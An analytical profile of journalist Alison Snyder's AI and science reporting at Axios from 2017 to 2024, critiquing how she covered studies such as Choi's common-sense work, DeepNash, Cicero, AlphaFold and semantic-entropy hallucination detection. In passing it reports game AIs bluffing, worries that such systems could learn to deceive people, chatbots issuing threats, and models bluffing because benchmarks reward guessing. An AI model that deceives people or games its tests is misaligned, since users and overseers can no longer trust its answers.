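# Alison Snyder's Reporting on AI Capabilities and Research at Axios

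## 2017 to 2022: a science newsletter that covered AI

Alison Snyder is a journalist and a managing editor at Axios, an American news company known for its email newsletters. From May 2017 to September 2024 she wrote Axios Science, a weekly newsletter about new research, and she often led it with studies of artificial intelligence. According to the Aspen Ideas festival, Snyder studied chemical engineering at MIT, then earned master's degrees in botany at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and in journalism at New York University. Before Axios she was an executive producer at The Washington Post, where she led the editorial team for Washington Post Live, the paper's events arm. She came to AI as a science reporter and covered it much as she covered other sciences, by reporting on a new paper with its authors' explanation and, if there was room, someone else's doubts.

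When Axios (2017) announced the newsletter, it listed medicine, space, neuroscience, physics "and more" as subjects, but not AI. In the first edition, Axios Science of May 18, 2017, Snyder promised readers an email every Thursday afternoon with some of the week's top science stories and conversations with leading researchers. Axios published much of its AI news elsewhere. In Axios Science of June 1, 2017, she pointed readers to a new Sunday newsletter by her colleague Steve LeVine on robots, AI and jobs, though her own lead story that day was about soft robots. She continued the newsletter for seven years, and her author page, Axios' *Alison Snyder*, lists the farewell edition under September 5, 2024.

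Axios Science was separate from Axios AI+, which started later and had other writers. In July 2023 Axios (2023) told subscribers to Login, its technology newsletter since 2017, that Login would become AI+ the following Monday. Ina Fried and Ryan Heath of the technology team wrote AI+, with a strong interest in companies and products, and planned regular reviews of new AI tools. An edition of Axios Science might cover an AI study alongside the Mars rover Curiosity and a reversal of the Earth's magnetic field. AI+ later ran some of Snyder's stories.

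Several reporters contributed to each newsletter, so not every story is Snyder's. Her byline covers each edition of *Axios Science* as a whole, as in the December 1 edition (Snyder, 2022), while colleagues' items carry a credit near the top, such as "Axios' Miriam Kramer writes". An item there with no such credit is therefore almost certainly hers. For stories from elsewhere at Axios, it is safe to count only those where a byline or the text names her.

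### Smart Brevity

Axios calls its house style Smart Brevity. Items are short, and recurring labels mark what kind of information comes next. The company's founders wrote a book about the style, and Snyder (2022) advertised the book in *Axios Science* that September. The six labels that matter most in a research story all appear in the April 8, 2021 issue of *Axios Science*, across Snyder's items on AI in biology, antiviral drugs and a colony of macaques.

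| Label | Its job | Example from April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Why it matters | A reason to read on | Some people will refuse COVID-19 vaccines and new variants are likely, so doctors will need antiviral drugs |
| How it works | The mechanism | Antivirals stop a virus as it attaches to a cell, copies itself there or leaves |
| What they found | The result | After a hurricane, macaques formed new bonds instead of strengthening old ones |
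| Yes, but | The caveat | An algorithm's prediction does not prove that a drug is potent enough to help patients |
| Between the lines | Interpretation | AI finds patterns faster than people can, but so far it has mostly served to recommend films, songs and products |
| The bottom line | The thought to leave with | Biology could drive the next advances in machine learning |

The "Yes, but" in the AI story comes within the first few paragraphs, directly under the claim it qualifies. Snyder had just described a way to look for COVID-19 drugs. An algorithm compares gene expression (which genes are active, and how strongly) in infected cells with gene expression in cells treated with thousands of different drugs, then predicts which drugs might inhibit the virus. The caveat came from Kris White of the Icahn School of Medicine, who was doing this kind of research himself and, Snyder noted, had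 not yet published it.

This leaves little room for methods. In the same story, Snyder covered a study of Alzheimer's disease in one sentence, writing that researchers used "a new technique" to see how genes behave in individual cells. She did not name the technique or the team, or give the number of patients. The format also weakens caveats, though less obviously. A fixed slot for objections makes it likely that one will appear, but the slot is about the same size whether the objection is minor or fatal, and a reader who knows little about the methods has trouble telling which it is.

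### Common sense, March 2018

Some of Snyder's AI coverage in the newsletter's first year was shared work. She contributed reporting to Axios' *The biggest AI stories of 2017*. For that piece, the site asked prominent people in the field at the end of 2017 to name the year's most important AI story. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, chose Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University. So did Andrew Moore, then the university's dean of computer science, who liked it because a poker player has to allow for an opponent who misleads.

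Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thought 2017 had produced nothing as spectacular as AlphaGo, the Go program of 2016, but he listed three impressive advances. The second was machine translation that uses "attention" instead of recurrence. This was the transformer, the design behind the GPT models and the chatbots that followed. Probably the most consequential AI result of 2017 therefore got one line in the survey, and Axios added that line in an update. The next month Snyder, O’Reilly and Ross (2018), in *The embodiment of Artificial Intelligence*, put AI first in a list of seven science stories to watch.

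Snyder's first substantial AI piece that is clearly her own is *Yejin Choi*, an interview Axios published on March 15, 2018. Choi was a computer scientist at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2) in Seattle. A month earlier, AI2's founder, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, had announced another $125 million for the institute. GeekWire reported that AI2 picked Choi to lead Project Alexandria, the common-sense initiative that the money backed.

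Choi defined common sense as fairly trivial everyday knowledge about people and the world, including what motivates people to act as they do. Her example was a household robot that has to choose a container large enough for leftover pie. AI systems of the time represented that sort of spatial knowledge poorly. They were also so specialized that a translation program could be useless for small talk, because nothing it had learned carried over.

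How could a machine pick up facts that nobody bothers to write down? Few people have ever read that elephants are bigger than butterflies, yet anyone can work it out. Choi described a paper called *Verb Physics*, which took an indirect route through verbs:

1. Collect a very large body of ordinary writing.
2. Look for patterns in what people do to what, such as the things they throw or enter.
3. Infer a physical relation from the verb. People enter and leave houses, so a house must be bigger than a person.

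The method is clever because it draws unstated knowledge from sentences about something else. The interview doesn't cover an obvious difficulty. People also enter contests and throw parties, and those phrases have no bearing on size, so the method has to rely on many examples. Snyder didn't report how often it was right or include another researcher's opinion of it.

In the short term, Choi planned to build a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. The later goal was to acquire enough knowledge to do well on it. The order makes sense because without a test, nobody could tell whether a system had common sense or had only produced a lucky answer.

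She also tied the subject to bias. Her group had studied film scripts and found that women in them had much less power than men, who fight and save the world while the women wait and look pretty. She said software could already catch some openly stated bias, but much bias is implied, and a system needs common sense to infer it.

Her argument was later tested on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and which people use to answer questions and write. An early one, OpenAI's GPT-2, did badly. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a persistent critic of the field, gave it a sentence about dropping matches on logs in a fireplace to see whether it would supply the word "fire". It produced "ick", and on another try an "irc channel full of people", according to Quanta Magazine (2020).

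GPT-3, its successor, resolved much of Choi's complaint about specialists. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's paper on the model, Amodei explained that a user could set it a wide range of tasks by asking in words or giving a few examples, where earlier models needed further training on thousands. Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, still called AI "narrow and brittle" because it lacked common sense. Two years later, in *The Joy of Why*, the mathematician Strogatz (2024) introduced her to listeners by saying that this lack was what gave language models away.

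By January 2025, Choi's plans had shifted to smaller models and questions that have more than one good answer, according to Stanford HAI's *Yejin Choi* (2025). She also recalled there that other researchers had looked down on common sense as a problem. In 2026, the leading chatbots can answer a written question about pie and containers. A robot that can put the pie away in any kitchen is harder to build, because it also has to see and grasp.

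### Brains, kettles and board games

Marcus appears again in Axios Science of August 8, 2019, where Snyder and her colleague Kaveh Waddell asked whether brains learn the way neural networks do. In a process called backpropagation, a network compares its prediction with the actual outcome and passes the error back through its layers, adjusting itself as it goes. This solves the credit-assignment problem, which is to work out which parts of a system should change so that the whole does better next time. Brains must solve that problem too, and nobody knows how. One dispute is over whether a neuron can send a signal to another neuron while receiving feedback from that neuron about what went wrong.

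The new evidence came from mice. Three scientists in Toronto and one from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recorded the animals' brain activity while showing them a steady pattern of moving shapes for hours and then breaking it, for instance with a square that moved the wrong way. Preliminary results pointed to a specific signal that passed between neurons only when the mice saw such an "error". Learning by backpropagation would need a signal like this. But a brain could use the signal quite differently, so the result does not show that mice learn by backpropagation.

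Snyder and Waddell were careful to call the question open in their second sentence, and two of the four researchers they quoted were wary. Marcus thought the models were far too simple for an organ as complex as the brain. Aaron Batista, a neuroscientist at the University of Pittsburgh, was happy to take inspiration from neural networks but did not expect to find the literal algorithm in the brain.

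Four months later, she co-reported a story about image recognition that led the December 7, 2019, issue of Axios Future, another of the company's newsletters. The standard test, ImageNet, mostly showed objects in expected places, such as a kettle on a stove. Researchers at MIT and IBM had built a harder benchmark, ObjectNet, by asking crowdsourced workers to photograph 313 household objects from many angles and against varied backgrounds. It contained 50,000 pictures, including some of a kettle in a bathroom. The performance of leading systems dropped by 40% to 45% on ObjectNet.

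Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, attributed the drop to overfitting, which the story neatly explained as teaching to the test. He may well have been right, but the story omits the starting scores, so a reader cannot tell whether 40% means percentage points or a share of the original score. It also lacks human results for comparison, because the researchers were still showing the pictures to human subjects at the time. An upside-down chair may be somewhat harder for people to recognize too, so nobody could yet say how much of the drop came from overfitting and how much from harder photographs.

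Axios covered the two biggest AI stories of 2020, but neither piece is certainly Snyder's. GPT-3 led Axios Future on July 22, 2020, and nothing in that issue indicates that she wrote it. On December 3, Axios (2020) reported in its science section that DeepMind had solved the long-standing problem of predicting the 3D structure of proteins with AlphaFold 2. That story has no byline, but she may have written it, since it ran on a Thursday, her publication day.

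Snyder's April 2021 story that mentioned COVID-19 drugs was about biology. Its larger argument was that biology might improve AI as well as benefit from it. Machine learning was good at finding correlations but left human scientists to work out causes, and data on how genes regulate one another might help produce algorithms that capture cause and effect. Snyder took this argument from Caroline Uhler and Anthony Philippakis, who ran a new $300 million centre at the Broad Institute for combining biology and machine learning. They had relevant expertise but also reason to be hopeful, and she quoted nobody who doubted the idea. She warned that genetic data drawn too heavily from one race, gender or region could skew predictions for everyone else. In September 2022 she led an edition with the use of AI to study how plants tolerate drought and heat.

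In her last confirmed AI lead of 2022, in Axios Science of December 1, Snyder returned to Moore's point about misleading opponents and described two programs that play games of hidden information. DeepMind's DeepNash had learned Stratego, in which neither player can see the ranks of the other's 40 pieces and there are far too many possible scenarios to search. It played about 5.5 billion games against itself over four months, then won 84% of its games against expert humans on an online platform, sometimes by bluffing. It also beat other Stratego programs more than 97% of the time, though Snyder noted that those programs play at an amateur level.

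Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, in which up to seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray one another. It combined a language model with a planning system that inferred the other players' intentions from what they wrote. In 40 games with five minutes for each move, it scored more than double the human average.

The item covers two papers from the journal *Science* in about 500 words, which leaves little room for methods. Snyder describes DeepNash's training in two sentences, saying that one algorithm learned through self-play and another steered the learning toward "an optimal strategy". She doesn't explain what "optimal" means when both sides are hiding their pieces, which was the hard part of the problem. Everyone she names or quotes is from DeepMind or Meta, and she attributes the worry that such systems could learn to deceive people to "some experts". She follows it with two of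 Meta's own statements, that Cicero had passed for human among 82 players and that its makers had kept it "largely honest and helpful". She includes no outside assessment of the second claim.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT the day before. The edition has no mention of it.

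## 2023 to spring 2024: what scientists made of the new chatbots

Three months after ChatGPT appeared, Snyder's newsletter was covering it heavily. For the next year or so, she mostly asked scientists in other fields how the new systems might help their work or affect people's minds. But she began with the head of a laboratory that was building its own chatbot.

### Demis Hassabis on when to release

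On March 2, 2023, Snyder led with an interview with Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and was its chief executive. Axios published the full interview as *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023). Hassabis told her that AI developers had to be "bold and responsible" and analyze a system's benefits and risks before any release, "every time". He meant that they should first study the system with the scientific method, then use the results to decide when and how to release it.

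The benefits he described were mainly scientific. He called AlphaFold the "poster child" for using AI to speed up research, and he wanted to apply DeepMind's algorithms to other problems, such as controlling the fuel in fusion reactors. He thought open-sourcing a version of AlphaFold helped science move at "digital speed", but he didn't think every system should be open source.

He was less enthusiastic about chatbots, which he said were useful but still "somewhat toy demonstrations" that lacked "really big things, like planning, reasoning, memory". He called generative AI, which produces text or images on request, "the fashion", and said people who had long been in the field knew that fashions pass. He thought it could be combined with other ways of learning as one part of a more general AI.

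Axios did not print Snyder's questions, but she probably asked Hassabis why Google, which owns DeepMind, had held back its chatbot tools until ChatGPT's success pushed it to release them. Some people suspected that Google had been protecting its search engine. Hassabis answered that a company has to respond to "the current dynamics", and that Google had delayed out of responsibility, not fear. These explanations are in tension, because if a rival's launch can change the timetable, safety testing does not fully control it. Snyder noted that the pressure to keep up could put speed ahead of safety, but she reported no example of a system that DeepMind's internal ethics board had delayed or stopped.

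Hassabis was the only researcher she quoted. She referred to people who doubt that game-playing programs lead to general intelligence only as "others". She added her own evidence by listing chatbots that companies had withdrawn or restricted after they produced false information, emotional outbursts or threats, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Meta's Galactica. She also quoted Snapchat's advance apology for its new bot's deficiencies. These examples supported Hassabis's case for caution, but they all came from other companies and so did not test DeepMind's record.

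The AlphaFold passage also contains a slip. Snyder wrote that "last summer" DeepMind had reported structures for 350,000 proteins, but that was the figure for summer 2021. By summer 2022 the total had passed 200 million.

Newsletter subscribers got a shorter version in *New AI territory* (Snyder, 2023). It stops at "toy demonstrations" and links to the rest, so only those who clicked through saw the list of failures, the question about Google and the abilities Hassabis thought were missing.

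Hassabis has consistently warned against haste. Perrigo (2025) recalled in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that he had told Time in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, that he would not advocate "moving fast and breaking things". At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. His remark about fashion has aged badly, since by December 2025 Google's advances with its Gemini models had set off a "code red" at OpenAI (Axios, *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*, 2025). He was right that the chatbots of early 2023 reasoned poorly, but that changed fairly quickly, and DeepMind's olympiad mathematics result came only 16 months after the interview.

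### Taking a machine's advice

Three weeks later, Snyder wrote about chatbot users in Axios' *How AI might change our judgment and decision-making* (2023), the web version of her March 23 lead. Psychologists had barely begun to study chatbots, so instead of focusing on a new study, she asked four researchers what they wanted to find out.

Tara Behrend, who studies work and organizations at Purdue University, was interested in what would count as productive. If anyone could "sneeze out 300 words" with ChatGPT, she said, originality might become the valuable part of the job, because the software would produce clichés. Snyder cautioned that originality is subjective, in both people and machines.

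Gaurav Suri, a psychologist and computational neuroscientist at San Francisco State University, wanted to know whether a chatbot would influence people's judgments as much as a human companion would. He cited Muzafer Sherif's 1930s experiments on social pressure, which used an illusion in which a stationary light in a dark room appears to move. Sherif asked people how far the light had moved, first alone and then in groups, and found that people in a group adjusted their estimates toward one another's.

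The comparison has a limit. Sherif's subjects had no way to measure the light, so other people's estimates were the best information they had. Someone who asks a chatbot for a date or a sum can check the answer elsewhere. Sherif's result probably applies best to questions of taste or judgment, where there is nothing to look up.

The story's only findings about machine advice concerned trust. Chiara Longoni, a behavioral scientist at Boston University, told Snyder that people seemed to have "a general distrust for machines and algorithms", and most do say they would rather have a human make a decision. Jennifer Logg of Georgetown University had found something different when people had to make a specific prediction. In the newsletter version of *An algorithm's advice*, Snyder (2023) wrote that they "prefer" an algorithm's advice to a person's, but Axios later changed the web version to say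 that they "use" it more.

"Use" is a much better verb than "prefer", which makes the two findings seem to contradict each other. "Use" makes it clear that one finding is about what people say they want in general and the other is about what they do with advice in front of them, so both can easily be true. The editor's note on the page explains only that Logg's evidence came from a 2019 study as well as an unpublished working paper, and doesn't mention the new verb. The 2019 study came out three years before ChatGPT, so it could not show how people treat a machine that chats with them, which Longoni raised as an open question.

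Snyder ended by suggesting that if these tools affected critical thinking, skill in prompting them might start to appear on résumés. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab later found significantly lower cognitive engagement in students who wrote essays with ChatGPT, according to Axios' *How AI is affecting me as a human (and journalist)* (2026). That fits the concern about critical thinking, but being less engaged while writing one essay doesn't necessarily make a student a worse thinker.

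### Simulated people

In her lead story of June 22, "Social scientists look to AI" (Axios, 2023), Snyder examined whether a language model could take the place of the person being studied. She covered two papers from the week before. In one, published in *Science*, Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, and his co-authors proposed using language models in place of some human participants. Grossmann told Snyder that a model could act as "a representation of the society". At a minimum, he and his co-authors wrote, simulated participants could generate hypotheses for researchers to confirm with real ones.

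In the other paper, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Kurt Gray, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and his colleagues gave the model 16 moral scenarios, then collected its judgments on 464 others. The judgments had a 95% correlation with human ones. "If you can give to GPT and get what humans give you," Gray asked, "do you need to give it to humans anyway?"

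Snyder doesn't explain the 95% figure, which is easy to misread. It is a correlation, so it measures how closely the model's ratings rise and fall with people's, not how often the two agree. If people rate three acts 1, 2 and 3 for wrongness and a model rates them 3, 5 and 7, the correlation is perfect even though the model's ratings are all higher.

Averages can also hide disagreement. If half of a group thinks an act is fine and the other half thinks it is terrible, a model that answers in the middle matches the group's average but not the view of anyone in it. Gray made a similar point, saying that GPT gives an average while social psychologists also care about how groups and cultures differ. He called the result "just one anecdote" and warned that the model combined people's responses in an opaque way that could distort them. Snyder didn't report whether the scenarios and human ratings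 were already online, where the model could have picked them up in training. If it did, that would be a serious problem for the comparison, because a model that has learned the answers to old scenarios may do much worse on new ones.

She covered the difficulties in a second item, giving them far more room than a "Yes, but" usually gets. She does not address a tension in it. Grossmann and his co-authors reasoned that models could represent a wider range of views than an ordinary survey because they learn from so much text. But he also told her that the models of the day represented an average and left out fringe and minority opinions, especially those of people who don't use social media, and that many languages were missing. Survey researchers need a wide range of views in the answers, which a wide range in the training text does not guarantee.

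Grossmann's solution was to give social scientists access to models before developers tune them to reduce bias. He wrote that developers want a model to reflect "the world that should be", while social scientists want "the world that is", including its prejudices. The request is reasonable, but an untuned model would still leave out people who never wrote anything online.

In the story, Snyder also mentioned a study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which a language model reproduced human results in experiments such as the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. She quoted only people involved in the two main papers. She gave one sentence to unnamed researchers who thought language models merely parroted their training, then several to Gray's reply that people also take their talking points from parents, books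 and the media.

### DNA, scrolls and whales

On November 17, Axios (2023) published Snyder's lead story on models that treat DNA as a language. A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and learns how they relate. DNA has only four letters, A, C, G and T, which cells read in groups of three called codons. Codons specify 20 amino acids, which form chains that make proteins. Snyder compared the 500,000 or so words of English with more than 200 million known proteins. Far more proteins are possible, since a chain of just 100 amino acids can take 20<sup>100</sup> forms, or about 10<sup>130</sup>. Biologists would therefore like a model that can identify the few worth making.

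She explained well why this is hard. DNA has no spaces between words as English does, so researchers have to decide where to cut it into tokens. The starting point matters too, because a cell that reads ATGGCC from the first letter gets ATG first, while one that starts a letter later gets TGG, which codes for a different amino acid. Joshua Dunn, a biologist at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, added that distant stretches of DNA affect one another, so a model has to connect them like sentences from different parts of a book. He was still "extremely optimistic".

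The story has no main study. The only DNA model Snyder named was Stanford University's HyenaDNA, which she said learns how genes are encoded and how the regions between them regulate their activity. She gave no results for it, so readers can't judge how far it had overcome the difficulties she had just explained.

In her "Yes, but" section, she cited Vaneet Aggarwal, a computer scientist at Purdue, who was concerned that where researchers collect samples could bias the training data. Kyunghyun Cho, of New York University and the biotechnology company Genentech, raised the more fundamental objection at the end. With human language, he said, AI speeds up what people already know how to do, while in biology "we're trying to figure out something we've never figured out ourselves". Anyone who reads English can spot a nonsensical sentence, but nobody can tell that a new protein sequence will fail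 just by looking at it, so after several rounds of filtering, someone has to make the molecule and test it.

Cho's point also helps in judging Snyder's other stories about AI as a research tool. Her March 23 edition had ended with an item on a contest to read scrolls that Vesuvius buried in AD 79. Brent Seales, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, and his team had released X-ray scans of two rolled-up scrolls, and the contest offered $1 million in prizes for using machine learning to find the faint traces of carbon ink. Contestants had until the end of the year to read four passages. They succeeded, and scholars could check the results because the text was Greek.

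In her May 9, 2024 edition, Snyder reported that researchers from MIT and Project CETI had analyzed nearly 9,000 codas, or patterns of clicks, exchanged by a Caribbean clan of at least 60 sperm whales. They found enough structure in the codas' rhythm, tempo and duration to call it an "alphabet". Snyder noted that the meaning of the codas is an open question.

AlphaFold 3, the lead story in the same edition, falls in between, because experiments can establish the right answer, but only slowly. The new version predicted not only the shapes of proteins but also how they interact with DNA, RNA and smaller molecules. It used diffusion, a method similar to the one behind image generators, starting with a cloud of atoms and refining it step by step.

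Snyder reported that the program's predictions were 40% to 80% accurate, depending on the type of interaction, and better than those of existing tools in almost every category. She didn't explain what counted as an accurate prediction, which makes the range hard to interpret. She also reported that, for flexible parts of proteins that have no single shape, the program could produce a plausible structure that cannot exist, much as a chatbot makes things up. John Jumper of DeepMind told her that the program flags its low confidence in such cases and that extra training data had reduced the problem, but he did not consider the interactions "solved".

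She quoted only Jumper and Hassabis on AlphaFold 3. "Some scientists", whom she did not name, thought that restrictions on DeepMind's public server, particularly for candidate drugs, could limit its usefulness. She gave a good deal of space to Hassabis's dream of a virtual cell, but an outside biologist who had tried the server would have told readers more.

### Bigger models, smaller models and bodies

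*Axios Science* ran no story on language models' reasoning or on emergent abilities (skills said to appear suddenly as models grow) in its editions of March 2, March 23, June 22, November 17 and December 7, 2023, and May 9, 2024.

Snyder wrote about scaling, which means improving models by making them larger and training them on more data. But on December 7, 2023, she led with researchers who were trying to make models smaller. Some language models had more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and were too expensive for many people to train or run. One alternative was distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher" instead of learning from the teacher's original data. Another was to use a denser network. Many connections in a large network have a strength of zero but still use computing power, so a denser network might do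 the same work with fewer connections.

Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Snyder that he and his collaborators had made a model that beat a GPT model 700 times its size on three language tasks. These included answering questions about a document and writing a program from instructions in Japanese. Snyder didn't give the margins or say which GPT model it was. Microsoft researchers had also distilled a GPT model to just over a billion parameters, and the smaller model matched larger ones on some tasks.

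Sara Hooker, who led the nonprofit research lab of the AI company Cohere, cautioned that student models still did worse than their teachers on "a long list" of rarer tasks, and that nobody knew how to make sure the teacher's examples covered them all. She was also the most enthusiastic person in the story, and saw the work as a threat to the decade-long trend toward ever-larger models. That seems too strong for distillation, since a student needs a large teacher that somebody has to build. The work did show that a company with one narrow job might not need to run the large model every day. It was less clear whether the company could legally train the small one, because some developers' terms forbade using their models to build competitors.

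The following March, Snyder covered a different challenge to scaling. Axios (2024) led AI+ with her story on March 15 and credited her by name. OpenAI and others were betting that bigger language models would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most things. Supporters of "embodied cognition" thought an intelligent system also had to learn by moving through the world.

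Her main example was a virtual fruit fly from Google DeepMind and the Janelia Research Campus, a neuroscience institute. The team combined a model of the fly's skeleton, a neural network trained on the behavior of real flies, and simulated physics, including gravity and airflow. They adjusted the virtual fly until it walked, flew and crawled upside down like real ones. Jochen Triesch and his colleagues in Frankfurt had built MIMo, a virtual 18-month-old child with five-fingered hands and touch-sensitive skin. It was less detailed than the fly but much faster to simulate, and they thought the skin mattered more than an exact body shape.

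All three researchers she quoted worked on bodies or brains, and none argued for scaling. Triesch told her that most of machine learning was "completely missing" what comes from interacting with the world. The fly is weak evidence for this claim because it learned by copying the movements of real flies and did not pick up general knowledge by exploring, though it may help explain how a body and a nervous system work together. MIMo is more relevant because Triesch's group built it to study how a child's mind develops, but Snyder reported no results from it.

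She did tell readers it was an open question whether any of this could help machines work in the physical world. In the longer web version, *What real bodies can show artificial minds* (Axios, 2024), MIT postdoctoral researcher Aran Nayebi called that "the hardest problem yet" in AI but pointed out that evolution had solved it in animals of every size.

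## June and July 2024: false answers, synthetic data and olympiad mathematics

In the summer of 2024, Snyder led two editions of *Axios Science* with papers about weaknesses of language models, each published in *Nature* that week. The second edition also reported on two DeepMind systems that had solved olympiad mathematics problems. She explained methods in more detail here than in most of her AI stories, so readers can check her explanations as well as the results she reported.

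### Ten answers about the Eiffel Tower

On June 20, Axios (2024) published her lead story on a way to detect some of a chatbot's false answers. Sebastian Farquhar, a computer scientist at Oxford, told her that the term "hallucination" had become useless because it covered so many kinds of error. He and his colleagues wanted to detect one kind, confabulation, in which a model makes up a wrong answer arbitrarily, so the answer changes when someone repeats the question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) gave the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. When they asked a model what the drug targets, using the same wording each time, it sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one.

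Their method measures how much the meaning of the answers varies:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output. The main experiments used ten answers.
2. Have another language model compare the answers. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. Work out each group's share of the total, *p*. The standard version adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in the group. A simpler version just counts the answers and works about as well.
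4. Calculate the semantic entropy, H = −Σ *p* log *p*, by adding up −*p* log *p* over all the groups.

Snyder's example was the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" Suppose a model gives these ten answers:

| Meaning | Wordings | Answers | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | "Paris" (3), "It's Paris" (3), "France's capital Paris" (1) | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Rome | "Rome" (1), "It's Rome" (1) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
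| Berlin | "Berlin" (1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant Paris, and 2.30 if the model named ten different cities. Anyone using the method has to choose a cut-off and treat answers to questions that score above it as suspect.

The method depends on this grouping. If each of the six wordings counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be 1.64, and a model that gave "Paris" in ten different wordings would get the maximum score even though its answer never changed. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from the Oxford research group OATML, describes a grouping error in which the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames.

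Snyder described the first two steps well but got the last one wrong. She wrote that the researchers calculated the entropy "for each group", as a measure of similarity among the responses in each cluster. They actually calculated it across the groups, which gives one number for the whole question. A separate score for each group would always be zero, because all the answers in a group mean the same thing. The stand-alone version published a day later, Axios' *Battling AI's error problem* (2024), partly fixed this by explaining that a mixture of the answers Paris, Rome and Berlin suggests confabulation, but it kept the words "for each group".

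The story's main number is also misleading. Snyder wrote that the method could determine whether an answer was correct "about 79% of the time", compared with 69% for a measure based on wording. Those figures are AUROC scores of 0.790 and 0.691, averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

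AUROC differs from the share of answers the method judges correctly, which depends on the cut-off and on how many answers are wrong. If a model gets 90 questions out of 100 right, a useless detector that approves every answer would be correct 90% of the time, yet its AUROC would be 0.5. Snyder's comparison still holds, since semantic entropy did rank answers better than the alternatives, but a reader would think that it correctly labels four answers in five. Time interpreted the number the same way, so the mistake was easy to make.

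Axios changed the sentence in the stand-alone version without improving it, writing that the method could tell whether an answer "is a confabulation" about 79% of the time. The researchers had only marked answers right or wrong, without separating confabulations from other errors. They called their result a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because errors it was never meant to catch counted against it.

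Snyder's caveats were better. Under "Yes, but," directly after the result, she wrote that the method would catch only inconsistent errors, not those a model had learned from bad data. This limit is serious because a model that answers "Rome" ten times gets the same perfect score as one that answers "Paris" ten times. She reported that the method needed five to ten times as much computing power as a normal chatbot exchange, which Farquhar told her would be a problem for some applications and "totally worth it" for others. She didn't mention two other failures the researchers had listed, systematic errors of reasoning and deliberate deception. The newsletter gave only Farquhar's Oxford post, and Axios added his job at Google DeepMind in the later version.

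Snyder quoted an outside researcher, Jenn Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research, who called the detection of confabulations "a big step in the right direction" but warned that people should still be cautious about accepting a model's output. Time's outside expert, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, was more doubtful and questioned whether anyone could build the method into a working chatbot.

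### "I'm not sure, but..."

Vaughan also co-wrote the study in Snyder's second item, which examined the effects of a chatbot expressing doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants had no AI help, while others saw answers from a fictional search engine. Depending on the group, these answers had no hedges, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", or impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but...". The researchers added the hedges at random to both right and wrong answers.

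Snyder correctly reported that people who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, and that impersonal hedges had a similar but not statistically significant effect. She left out the most useful finding, that the people who saw first-person hedges also got more questions right. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the hedges helped, because people who trust a system less may also reject its good advice. An exploratory analysis suggested that the improvement came from people relying less on wrong answers, though they still relied on them too much.

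Snyder gave the study's limitations more space than she usually did. Each person interacted with the system only once, and the researchers didn't study cultural differences or complex tasks such as writing an article. In a later experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, while sources and inconsistent explanations made them rely less on wrong answers. A chatbot that explains its answers may also need to show its sources.

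### Detecting false answers since 2024

Semantic entropy has done less well in later tests. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on the same sets of answers. On question answering, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.66 across four newer models. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the words of a single answer were for the model, beat it on all four. The comparison with the *Nature* result isn't exact, because Li and colleagues took five samples instead of ten and included multiple-choice questions, where grouping answers by meaning adds little. Farquhar and colleagues had also withheld the background passages that came with some of their questions, to make them harder. *BEACON* (2026), which argues for a rival detector, reports a similarly low AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy.

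Long answers are another problem. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied runs of consecutive false claims from four small models. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower for the later claims than for the first, although there were nearly four times as many later claims. For example, a model that has invented a person's birthplace may then consistently name a local school. Snyder's caveat about consistent errors therefore applies more widely than she suggested, because errors can become consistent partway through an answer.

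Estimating semantic entropy now takes less computation. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "semantic entropy probes", which some of the original team introduced later in 2024. A probe estimates the entropy from activity inside the network while the model writes a single answer, so researchers don't have to ask the question ten times.

Another approach is to stop models from guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that models, like students in exams, bluff because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. They wanted to change how the main benchmarks are scored. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer.

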